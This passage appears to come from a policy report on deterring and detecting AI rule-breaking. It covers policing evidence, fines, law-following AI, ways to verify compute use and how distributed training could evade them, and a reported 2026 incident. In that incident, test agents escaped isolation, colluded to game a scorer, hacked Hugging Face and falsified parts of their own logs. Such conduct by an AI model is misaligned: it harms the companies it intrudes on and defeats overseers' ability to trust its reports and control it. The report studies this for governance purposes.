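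None of the five studies concerned companies. A company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate the quantities in Becker's model, so larger fines may well deter it better than longer sentences deter teenagers.

### Two places that lost their police

One way to find out what police change is to look at what happens when they are removed. The German occupiers of Denmark dissolved the Danish police on 19 September 1944 because they saw them as a potential military threat, according to the National Museum of Denmark. Nagin reports that street crimes such as robbery rose sharply and immediately, while fraud changed less.

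Denmark's police disappeared for reasons unrelated to the crime rate, which makes the case more informative than a comparison of cities that chose how many officers to hire. But Denmark was also under occupation, and sabotage, strikes and shortages may have caused some of the extra robbery. These conditions are less likely to explain the difference between robbery and fraud, because a general breakdown of order would probably have increased both. The difference suggests that officers on the street mainly prevent offences that people commit there.

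Montreal was without its police for less than a day in October 1969, when officers and firemen went on strike for more pay. According to Time's *City Without Cops*, officers failed to report for the eight o'clock morning shift, and the first bank had been robbed by 11.20. By the time the strike ended, robbers had held up six banks, crowds had looted more than a hundred shops, and two men had been shot dead. A sniper killed one of them, a provincial policeman, while taxi drivers and their supporters attacked the garage of a limousine company with exclusive rights at the airport. The province called in soldiers and passed an emergency law that set fines of up to $100 a day for each striking officer, and the police returned shortly after midnight.

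Montreal was unusually violent even before the strike. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot* describes bank robberies, gang violence, a separatist bombing campaign and the highest homicide rate in Canada. The taxi drivers already had their grievance, and the absence of firefighters would have made any fire worse. The strike shows that a city with many people ready for violence can deteriorate within hours, but it does not show how much crime police prevent on an ordinary day.

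Most Montrealers did nothing worse than drive through red lights. Time blamed most of the damage on a fairly small group of criminals, militant students and separatists, whom opportunists joined once the looting had begun. Policing can have a strong effect even if it changes the behavior of only a few people, as the Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes explained in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966). He imagined a city of a million men in which rapes rise from a hundred to a thousand a year after the law stops punishing rape. A psychologist might call the law unimportant because at least 999,000 men still behave as before, but the increase is a catastrophe for the city.

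Andenaes also warned against inferring too much from people's first reaction. People learn from punishment that an act is wrong as well as risky, and over time they may obey from habit, even when nobody could catch them. If offenders went unpunished for years, others might lose that habit one by one. A sixteen-hour strike is too short to reveal such a slow change.

### What extra officers prevent

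Governments more often decide whether to add police than whether to have any. In July 1994, a bomb at the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires killed 85 people, and a week later the government posted police at every Jewish and Muslim building in the country. Because the location of these buildings had nothing to do with car theft, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) could use the postings to test whether police deter it. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, they counted car thefts per block in three neighbourhoods from April to December and compared blocks that had gained a guard with blocks that had not. Thefts fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks, with no appreciable effect beyond the immediate area.

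The effect on nearby blocks is less certain. In an earlier draft, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that thefts rose there by about as much as they fell on the guarded blocks, so the police had no overall effect. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in a re-examination also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, pointed out that the government had taken some officers away from unguarded blocks and that crime may have moved there too.

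If thieves move from guarded blocks to unguarded ones, comparing the two exaggerates how much guards reduce theft. Suppose two blocks each normally lose ten cars a year, and a new guard on one makes thieves take six of its cars from the other instead. The guarded block now loses four cars and the other loses sixteen, a difference of twelve, although the total is still twenty. The Buenos Aires study is therefore good evidence that thieves avoid a visible officer, but much weaker evidence that they steal less overall.

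Later research on hot spots, the few places where crime is concentrated, is more encouraging about displacement. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of these places, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin describes a review of nine such evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. None found much displacement to neighbouring streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

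He thinks officers achieve most of this as sentinels, whose presence stops people from trying. Faster responses to emergency calls do not seem to lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left. An authority's record of punishments is therefore a poor measure of deterrence. An AI regulator that had never fined anyone might have deterred every breach or failed to notice the breaches that occurred.

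The best estimates for whole police forces come from *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022). The paper used federal homicide records from 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018, according to Barnard College's *Prof. Morgan Williams Jr. Publishes New Research*. Every 10 to 17 additional officers prevented roughly one homicide a year. The effect per head of population was twice as large for Black victims as for white victims.

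The same officers also arrested many more people for minor matters such as drinking in public or possessing drugs. Penn Today's *When police forces grow, homicides drop, low-level arrests increase* and Barnard College report seven to 22 extra low-level arrests per officer. That works out to between 70 and about 370 extra arrests for each homicide prevented. In a working-paper version, Chalfin and colleagues described this as a disproportionate burden on Black Americans, and reported that cities with large Black populations did not share equally in the benefits of larger forces. So Black Americans gained more from the average extra officer but also bore more of the burden. The estimates also don't show that the minor arrests were necessary because, as Nagin notes, studies of police numbers reveal little about which of an officer's activities prevent serious crime.

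### The New York slowdown

A police protest offered some evidence on this. In December 2014 a gunman murdered two New York police officers, and many of their colleagues, already angry with the city's politicians, stopped doing any work they considered optional. For about seven weeks they still answered calls but made few arrests and issued few summonses for petty offences.

Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of major crime fell when police cut back proactive policing. Major crime should have risen if strict treatment of petty offences prevents it. The fall was about 3% to 6%, according to ShortCutsTV's *Broken Windows Revisited*. Davis Vanguard reports in *Proactive Policing May Increase Major Crime, NY Study Finds* that burglary, serious assault and grand larceny fell, but murder, rape, robbery and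 car theft did not fall substantially. Sullivan and O'Keeffe inferred that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crime.

PsyPost's *Aggressive policing tactics actually make crime worse, study suggests* quotes Sullivan as saying that the researchers could rule out under-reporting as an explanation but had not identified what linked policing and crime. *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?* (Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams, 2024) re-examined the study. In an earlier draft of this replication, Williams (2021) found little evidence of a short-term change in major crime in either direction.

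A null result would still weaken the case for strict enforcement, since the city seems to have gone seven weeks with many thousands fewer summonses and no measurable harm. But it does not contradict the research on police presence. New York's officers were still on patrol, and a burglar who saw a patrol car could not know that the officers inside were refusing to write parking tickets. Seven weeks may also be too short for habits to change, as in Montreal.

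### How much of this applies to an AI company

Policing is best at preventing robbery in public places, which has little in common with the offences of an AI company. A company that shortens a safety test does so out of public view. The closest crime to this in Denmark was fraud, which depended less on visible police. An AI authority cannot expect the effects measured in Minneapolis just by hiring inspectors. It would need a different kind of sentinel, such as an inspector inside the company who sees the test results as they come in.

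Andenaes distinguished acts that most people consider wrong whatever the law says, such as theft, from acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them. He thought that if punishment ended, conscience and the opinion of others would still restrain people from the first kind for some time, but that obedience to laws against the second kind depended essentially on effective sanctions. Releasing a model known to be dangerous belongs to the first kind, while testing it for 60 days when a regulation requires 90, or filing a report late, is closer to a parking offence. Much of AI regulation consists of requirements like these last two, so engineers' goodwill is unlikely to be enough to secure compliance.

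### A fine of $600 million

Suppose an AI company has an annual turnover of $20 billion, and the maximum fine for breaking a safety rule is 3% of turnover, which is the ceiling in EU law for providers of general-purpose models. The largest possible fine is then $600 million. If skipping the rule gains the company $200 million, Becker's condition is

*p* × $600 million > $200 million

so *p* must be greater than one in three. With a one-in-five chance of detection the company expects to pay $120 million, and still comes out $80 million ahead by breaking the rule. With an even chance it expects to pay $300 million and does better to comply.

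This assumes that every detected breach immediately leads to the maximum fine and has no other consequence. The result is quite sensitive to these assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing in the original example.

| Change to the example | Detection must be likelier than |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The company must also give up the $200 million gain if caught | 25% |
| Being caught costs the company a further $400 million in lost business | 20% |
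| The fine comes four years later, and the company discounts the future at 10% a year | 49% |
| The authority usually imposes half the maximum | 67% |
| Skipping the rule gains $600 million or more | No probability is high enough |

Detection is only the first of the steps Nagin lists. If the authority notices 60% of breaches and proves 70% of those, and 80% of its fines survive appeal, the company pays for about 34% of its breaches, which is barely enough to deter it in the original example. An authority that concentrates on finding breaches but loses in court may therefore deter very little.

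The model also treats the company as a single person. In practice, a manager may gain from a breach that loses the company money, by earning a bonus for an early release and leaving before shareholders pay the fine. Penalties for individual executives would reduce this mismatch, as would a rule that lets the company take bonuses back.

Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous penalties is not available here because the law caps the fine. Without a legal cap, the company's wealth would still limit what it could pay. Once the fine reaches its limit, only a better chance of detection can increase deterrence.

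### Where the threat of punishment fails

The threat of being sued deters a company less when the harm could exceed what it can pay. Imagine a company worth $50 billion whose new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A $1 billion precaution would remove the danger, and society would benefit because the expected damage is $5 billion. But the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It therefore saves money on average by taking the risk, even if it is certain to be caught and sued for everything it has. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. The authority could also fine the company for skipping the precaution, whether or not an accident follows, but to deter the company on its own, the expected fine would have to exceed $1 billion.

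If the harm is irreversible, punishment comes too late to help the victims, so the threat of it has to work the first time. Deterrence is rarely that reliable. A 13% fall in crime calls can be a good result for a city, but in the earlier example of a million independent actors, the same 13% fall in each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe would reduce the yearly risk only from 63% to about 58%. To prevent irreversible harm, an authority needs to make the act impossible or stop it in time.

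A race can make a fine look cheap even when the company is certain to be fined. If the company believes that cutting a test will raise its chance of winning a $50 billion market by five percentage points, the expected gain is $2.5 billion, more than four times the maximum fine. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second may not care how large the fine is.

A suspension may be a better penalty in such a case, because the company hoped to gain time. If it saves three months by skipping a test and has an even chance of being caught, a suspension of more than six months takes away the expected advantage. This works only if the authority can suspend a release quickly and foreign rivals are not free to use the delay.

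An AI agent raises a more basic difficulty, because Becker's offender dislikes losing money or freedom, while an agent has neither and may not mind losing anything. Threatening to switch an agent off would have no effect if it didn't mind, and an agent that did prefer to keep running might respond by hiding what it had done, as some human offenders do. An authority can still punish the company or user behind the agent, and this will often be enough, since they can choose a safer system or supervise it better. Such punishment deters less when nobody intended the act or could readily have prevented it.

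### Law-following AI

One reply is to build agents that obey the law without needing a threat. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe that people use computers to commit crimes, and that agents as good as human experts at computer work could perform the same acts. They want developers to design agents to obey human laws. In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, Cullen O'Keefe defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, interprets them by legal methods, and assumes they apply to it as they would to a person. It does so even if its user doesn't want it to.

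Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to obtain a competitor's customer list by any means. A merely loyal agent might break into the competitor's computers, but a law-following agent would refuse, because a person who did that would be committing a crime. If the manager asked only for more customers, without mentioning the law, the law-following agent should still look for them without breaking into anything.

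This resembles what Andenaes described in people who have grown up with the law and no longer think of breaking it. In people the habit takes years to form and depends partly on seeing others punished, while developers hope to produce something similar through training. If they succeeded, the agent would obey even with no chance of being caught.

Current law generally addresses people and organisations, so an AI agent has no legal duties of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents such duties without the full rights of a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this idea their central innovation. She looks for precedents in comparative law, including Spanish law, and examines whether the proposal is technically feasible.

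It is doubtful that developers can build an agent that reliably obeys the law. They cannot yet confirm that training has produced a settled disposition to obey, because an agent may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Many laws also depend on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts may settle only years later. An agent that had to decide in the meantime would be judging its own case, which Locke thought people do badly. An agent may also work in several countries at once, and one country may require an act that is an offence in another.

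Even an AI agent that always obeyed the law could be dangerous. It would have no legal reason to refuse to do something extremely dangerous that no legislature had yet thought to forbid. It might also find that the easiest way to reach a goal is to persuade people to change the law. Law-following is therefore at best one part of making agents safe. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the organisers' report, the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), does not claim that they reached a consensus.

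Somebody would also have to make developers adopt the design. A company may prefer to sell agents that do whatever a customer asks, and a criminal who has stolen a model can try to train it to stop obeying the law. Governments have some influence as customers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government entrusts agents with its powers, it should verify that they will obey the law even when officials order them not to. A government can impose this condition on its suppliers without fining anyone. For developers that don't supply governments, the requirement would be another rule they might gain by breaking, but the threat of a fine can deter a company even though it can't deter the company's agent.

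## Detection: how an authority would learn of a violation

Even a large fine does little to deter a company that expects its breach to go unnoticed. Police learn of most crimes because someone reports them or because officers go looking. Each method has a counterpart for AI, but some are weak because a breach of an AI rule may happen entirely inside a data center.

### How police find out, and what corresponds to it for AI

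Most police cases start with a victim's report. The nearest equivalent for AI is an incident report, in which a company tells the authority that something has gone wrong with its system. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations. The comparison with police work is weak because the company that must report an incident is often the one that caused it. When a company skips a safety test, there is no victim to complain. Even when there is a victim, such as a hospital whose records an AI agent has copied, it may not notice because the original records are still there.

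An officer on patrol sometimes sees an offence as it happens. Authorities can look for large data centres in a similar way. Rahman thinks the biggest ones take up too much land and use too much electricity to hide from satellites and grid monitoring. But a satellite image cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Governments could also track the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry, records of each change of owner, and checks on buyers' identities. This is closer to a vehicle register than to a patrol. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects new chips to be fairly easy to track because very few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers moved them without records.

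Informants have a much better counterpart in whistleblowers, because a company's staff know which tests it skipped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial offences 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill to do something similar for illegal chip exports. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against governments, whose employees a foreign programme cannot easily reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the method depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people could know if AI agents take over more of a company's research, and the agents may not report violations themselves.

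Officials in many countries may enter a bar without suspecting a violation, because the owner accepted inspections as a condition of the licence. Barnett suggests resident inspectors for AI developers, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company could not ask such an inspector to leave, as it could an evaluator it had invited. An inspector in a bar can see a fifteen-year-old holding a beer, but one in a data centre needs measurements, because the machines look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

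### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose a country requires a licence for any training run above a certain amount of compute. Training adjusts a model on large amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. According to Baker and colleagues, the authority has to establish that operators use their chips as declared and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

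*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method it calls "compute accounting". The operator declares how many chips it has and which jobs they ran. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of those jobs to check that they give the declared results. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the checks satisfy inspectors about 14 million of those, 400,000 remain unaccounted for, so the site could not have done a forbidden run that needs 2 million that month.

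However, ten such sites under one owner would have 4 million unverified chip-hours in total, enough for two forbidden runs if the owner could combine them. Re-running jobs also requires a computing facility that the operator trusts with its secrets and the inspectors trust to produce accurate results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order".

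Inspectors also need evidence that does not come from the operator, such as measurements of a site's electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the use of a meter outside the operator's control to detect this rhythm. When the operator did nothing to hide it, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

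At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because each day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites then set off an alarm. They have not yet tested the method on a real facility, and some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm.

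Readings from the chips themselves provide more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded readings such as temperature, power and memory use once a second during 1,404 runs of various jobs on nine kinds of chip. Training requires more calculation than inference on the same data because it also involves working backwards through the model to adjust it. Software given only the readings, without access to the models or data, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs. The test used real chips, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, but a chip's owner could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

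A third kind of evidence is the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that computes a hash of all this traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The inspectors keep the hashes while the operator keeps the data, and the inspectors can later have a secure facility check randomly chosen records. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one misreported record about 96% of the time (1 − 0.999^3,200), however many records there were. The device exists only as a design, and it would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but not to train one there.

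An operator who secretly trained a model would have to deal with all of this evidence at once. If it declared a month of answering customers' questions but the power meter showed the rhythm of training, inspectors could ask for some of that month's records. Invented records would not match the hashes, and if the operator handed over the real ones, a re-run might show that the declared jobs account for too few chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if the operator refused to cooperate. If the rhythm came from processing a batch of documents instead of training, the same records would help to clear the operator.

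None of these measurements would reveal a data centre that the authority did not know about. The authority would still need chip registries, financial records, satellite images and informants to find one.

### Checking a rule without reading everything on the chip

A company has good reason to keep inspectors away from its models, since a frontier model is worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed security system that would let a chip prove it had followed a rule without revealing the rest of its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

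If the rule limits the total compute used to train a model, each guarantee processor tracks its own chip's share of the work. The processors then combine their results and issue a digitally signed statement that the total is below the limit. The authority learns that the company kept the rule, but not the exact total or what the model can do. Similarly, a tachograph in a lorry records how long the driver has driven, but not the cargo.

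If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret key and can no longer sign statements about the chip. Petrie and colleagues also describe versions that enforce a rule by blocking forbidden jobs. The guarantee processor could require a software update every three months, say, and block the chip if the update did not arrive. Whoever controlled the updates could then disable a great many computers, so who holds that power matters as much as the engineering. The proposal's options range from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together.

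Doing all this in software would be simpler, but ordinary monitoring software, though cheap, is easy to tamper with. According to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, mathematical techniques could in theory prove some of the same claims without special hardware, but they remain "egregiously expensive" for AI.

The hardware is not ready. A *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The technical volume of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still listed the tamper-evident case, a trustworthy guarantee processor and automated rule checking as future projects, and these make up most of the device. In 2026 Barnett said that work on monitoring chips was at an early stage and had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations to withstand attacks by states.

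The UK's AI Security Institute has already run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. The pilot used existing security features on chips to keep safety tests confidential. But Baker and colleagues doubt that such features would stop a determined attacker, and mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Secure versions could require replacing millions of expensive chips. Until those are in place, inspectors will probably have to rely on people and on devices outside the chips, such as power meters.

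### Why screening users differs from inspecting data centres

Every detection method makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how rare violations are. Suppose an authority screens 100 million users of AI services, of whom 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that its software is excellent, flagging 99% of the dangerous users and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones.

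The software finds 99 of the 100 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, or about 100,000. Only about one in a thousand flagged users is dangerous, and investigators have to examine every case to find out which. If each case takes two hours, the work will occupy more than a hundred investigators for a year.

For half of the flagged users to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower. A second test of the same quality could achieve this if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, since it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 100,000 to about 100. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a virologist who asks alarming questions for good reasons is likely to set off both tests.

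Now suppose the authority inspects 300 large data centres, three of which are breaking a rule. The table shows the results for the same test and for one with a 3% false-alarm rate, roughly the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured.

| | 100 million users, 0.1% false alarms | 300 data centres, 0.1% false alarms | 300 data centres, 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violators | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Violators flagged | 99 | About 3 | About 3 |
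| Innocents flagged | About 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | About 9 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.1% | 91% | 25% |

The same test works much better for data centres because one in a hundred of them is breaking the rule, compared with one in a million users. Even with the worse test, inspectors would have only about twelve sites to visit. Among 100 million users, a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag three million innocent people.

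A company that the authority wrongly suspects may lose a few days to inspectors, while an innocent user may have a stranger read months of private conversations. This is a strong reason to monitor data centres rather than users for as long as that is enough to detect violations.

### From large sites to ordinary users

Inspecting only training runs above a certain size may not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so models with the same abilities will sooner or later fall below the threshold. The government can then lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should review the threshold regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the EU's without the full approval of Parliament.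 Each reduction brings more people under inspection, starting perhaps with smaller cloud companies and universities. If one graphics card were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, inspections would have to extend to people's homes.

The speed of this change is very uncertain. Aaron Scher and colleagues have proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. The table shows how long it would be before a hypothetical dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today could be trained on 16, and then on one, if the chips and the length of the training run stayed the same.

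| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until 16 chips are enough | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 years | 23 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 8 years |
| 60 | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

The slowest rate comes from a scenario in which Rahman assumes that a strict treaty has held back software research. The other two are the ends of Barnett's range, which is too wide to help much in planning an institution. The table also concerns a model of fixed ability. The most capable models may need large sites for much longer, so an authority concerned only with those models could keep its scope narrow, but one that wanted to stop anyone from training a model that could help build a biological weapon would have to broaden its scope.

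Developers could also divide a large training run among many small sites that communicate over the internet. Rahman estimates that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to exceed the EU's threshold, and $3.8 billion to exceed California's, without any site large enough to require registration under Scher's proposal. These estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used about a twentieth of the compute at the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of that at California's. Rahman acknowledges that some of his assumptions favour the evader, such as an ample supply of good training data.

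The spread of finished models is a harder problem. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are also easy to copy. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that a company has deleted every copy. If a dangerous model leaked, the authority would have to watch everyone who could run it, which would produce false alarms. At the extreme, it might want something like Bostrom's panopticon.

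A narrow inspectorate could gradually become a system of general surveillance without anyone intending it. Each expansion would look like a reasonable response to the last as the equipment needed to cause the same danger became more common.

The measures that affect the most people are not the most useful ones against hidden training. Rahman compared possible countermeasures by their effectiveness and by their burden on people who are doing nothing wrong. He rejected limits on internet speed because the burden would be extreme, and monitoring internet traffic because it would hardly work. The measures he recommends, which include chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections at short notice, impose a low or very low burden. These findings are less reassuring about a leaked model, because someone could run it on a few chips without accomplices or large purchases.

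Researchers disagree about how long detection will remain possible. Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and wants governments to act early by tracking chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to grow. It also cites a more sceptical scholar of internet governance, Milton Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general, which would mean that a narrow inspectorate was never feasible.

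Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have reason to stress how quickly the opportunity could pass. But Barnett also notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. At the slower of his two rates, an inspectorate that took three years to set up would have about three useful years before the model in the table needed only 16 chips. At the faster rate, the model would need only one chip before the inspectors had started work.

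## Investigating and stopping an AI system: who holds these powers today

After someone detects a breach, an authority has to find out who is responsible and stop any harm under way. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was an early test of both tasks with AI agents as the intruders. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did most of the investigating, with outside help it chose. The attack had wound down before the company knew about it.

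### The July intrusion

OpenAI was testing its agents on computer security problems, some of which were impossible to solve. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages and looked together for ways to cheat. Eventually they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

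Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, three days after contacting Hugging Face as a possible victim, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. It announced this the next day.

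After a burglary, the victim finds the forced door and detectives look for the burglar. Hugging Face could examine the break-in on its own systems, but much of the evidence about who was responsible was in OpenAI's records. A detective would have had little reason to ask a judge for a warrant to search those records while OpenAI looked like another worried customer. The quick identification depended on OpenAI's monitoring and its willingness to publish what it found.

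A power to switch the agents off would not have helped either. Wijk and colleagues report that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they do not know why so many ended then. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Those signals were inside the company, so an official with the power to order a halt would have relied on OpenAI, or an inspector on its premises, to notice them.

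### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. It asked METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents had sent each other.

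OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own systems, how it had investigated the events, and the changes it planned to make. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

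Wijk and colleagues still produced a useful result, correcting the common belief that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. However, the terms kept them from examining why OpenAI took a week to notice, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

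Relying on invitations can also subtly affect the report itself. The investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the problem. But a detective who needed the suspect's permission to investigate the next crime would face the same problem.

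Air crash investigation offers an alternative model. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without the airline's consent. It can subpoena records and it writes its own report, but it cannot punish anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide the facts. A similar board for AI could investigate serious incidents without relying on companies to invite it back, and prosecutors or regulators would build any case for punishment separately.

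Even a board with full access would have trouble reading the evidence. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. An investigator who spent one minute on each would need about seven months of full-time work. The records of individual agents were also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents had also falsified part of the account of their own actions in roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was on a small scale. An authority would therefore be unwise to treat an agent's log as independent evidence, like footage from a neighbour's camera, unless the company keeps the log where the agent cannot alter it.

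### The public inquiries

On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details, and he called it reckless to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' safety (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, Business Standard, 2026).

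California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, about eighty days after the attack began. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into the company's security incidents. Unlike with an invitation, the company cannot choose the dates a subpoena covers, although it can ask a court to narrow it. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

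The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the agency plans to issue formal demands for information and compel executives to testify. The FTC also wants information from METR, the outside investigator. That is reasonable from the FTC's point of view, but it gives the next company another reason to hesitate before letting METR in, because METR is now a source of evidence in an official inquiry.

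Companies found other incidents by reviewing their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April. It disclosed this at the end of July. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test and attributed the incident to a mistake by Irregular, the contractor running the test.

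An OpenAI agent that was looking for information also reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said the agent had not reached anyone's personal health data, but it notified the government only after a delay. Such a delay matters even when the harm is small, because a system's owner who doesn't know about an intrusion cannot close the gap, check what else the intruder touched or preserve records that may be routinely deleted after a few weeks.

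A reporting deadline helps only if the rule covers the incident and somebody has noticed it. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", so a developer that does not look for incidents has no deadline to meet. The law's definition is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the July intrusion apparently did not. If an AI system deceives its developer to get around controls, that can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents met that condition.

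### The suspect problem

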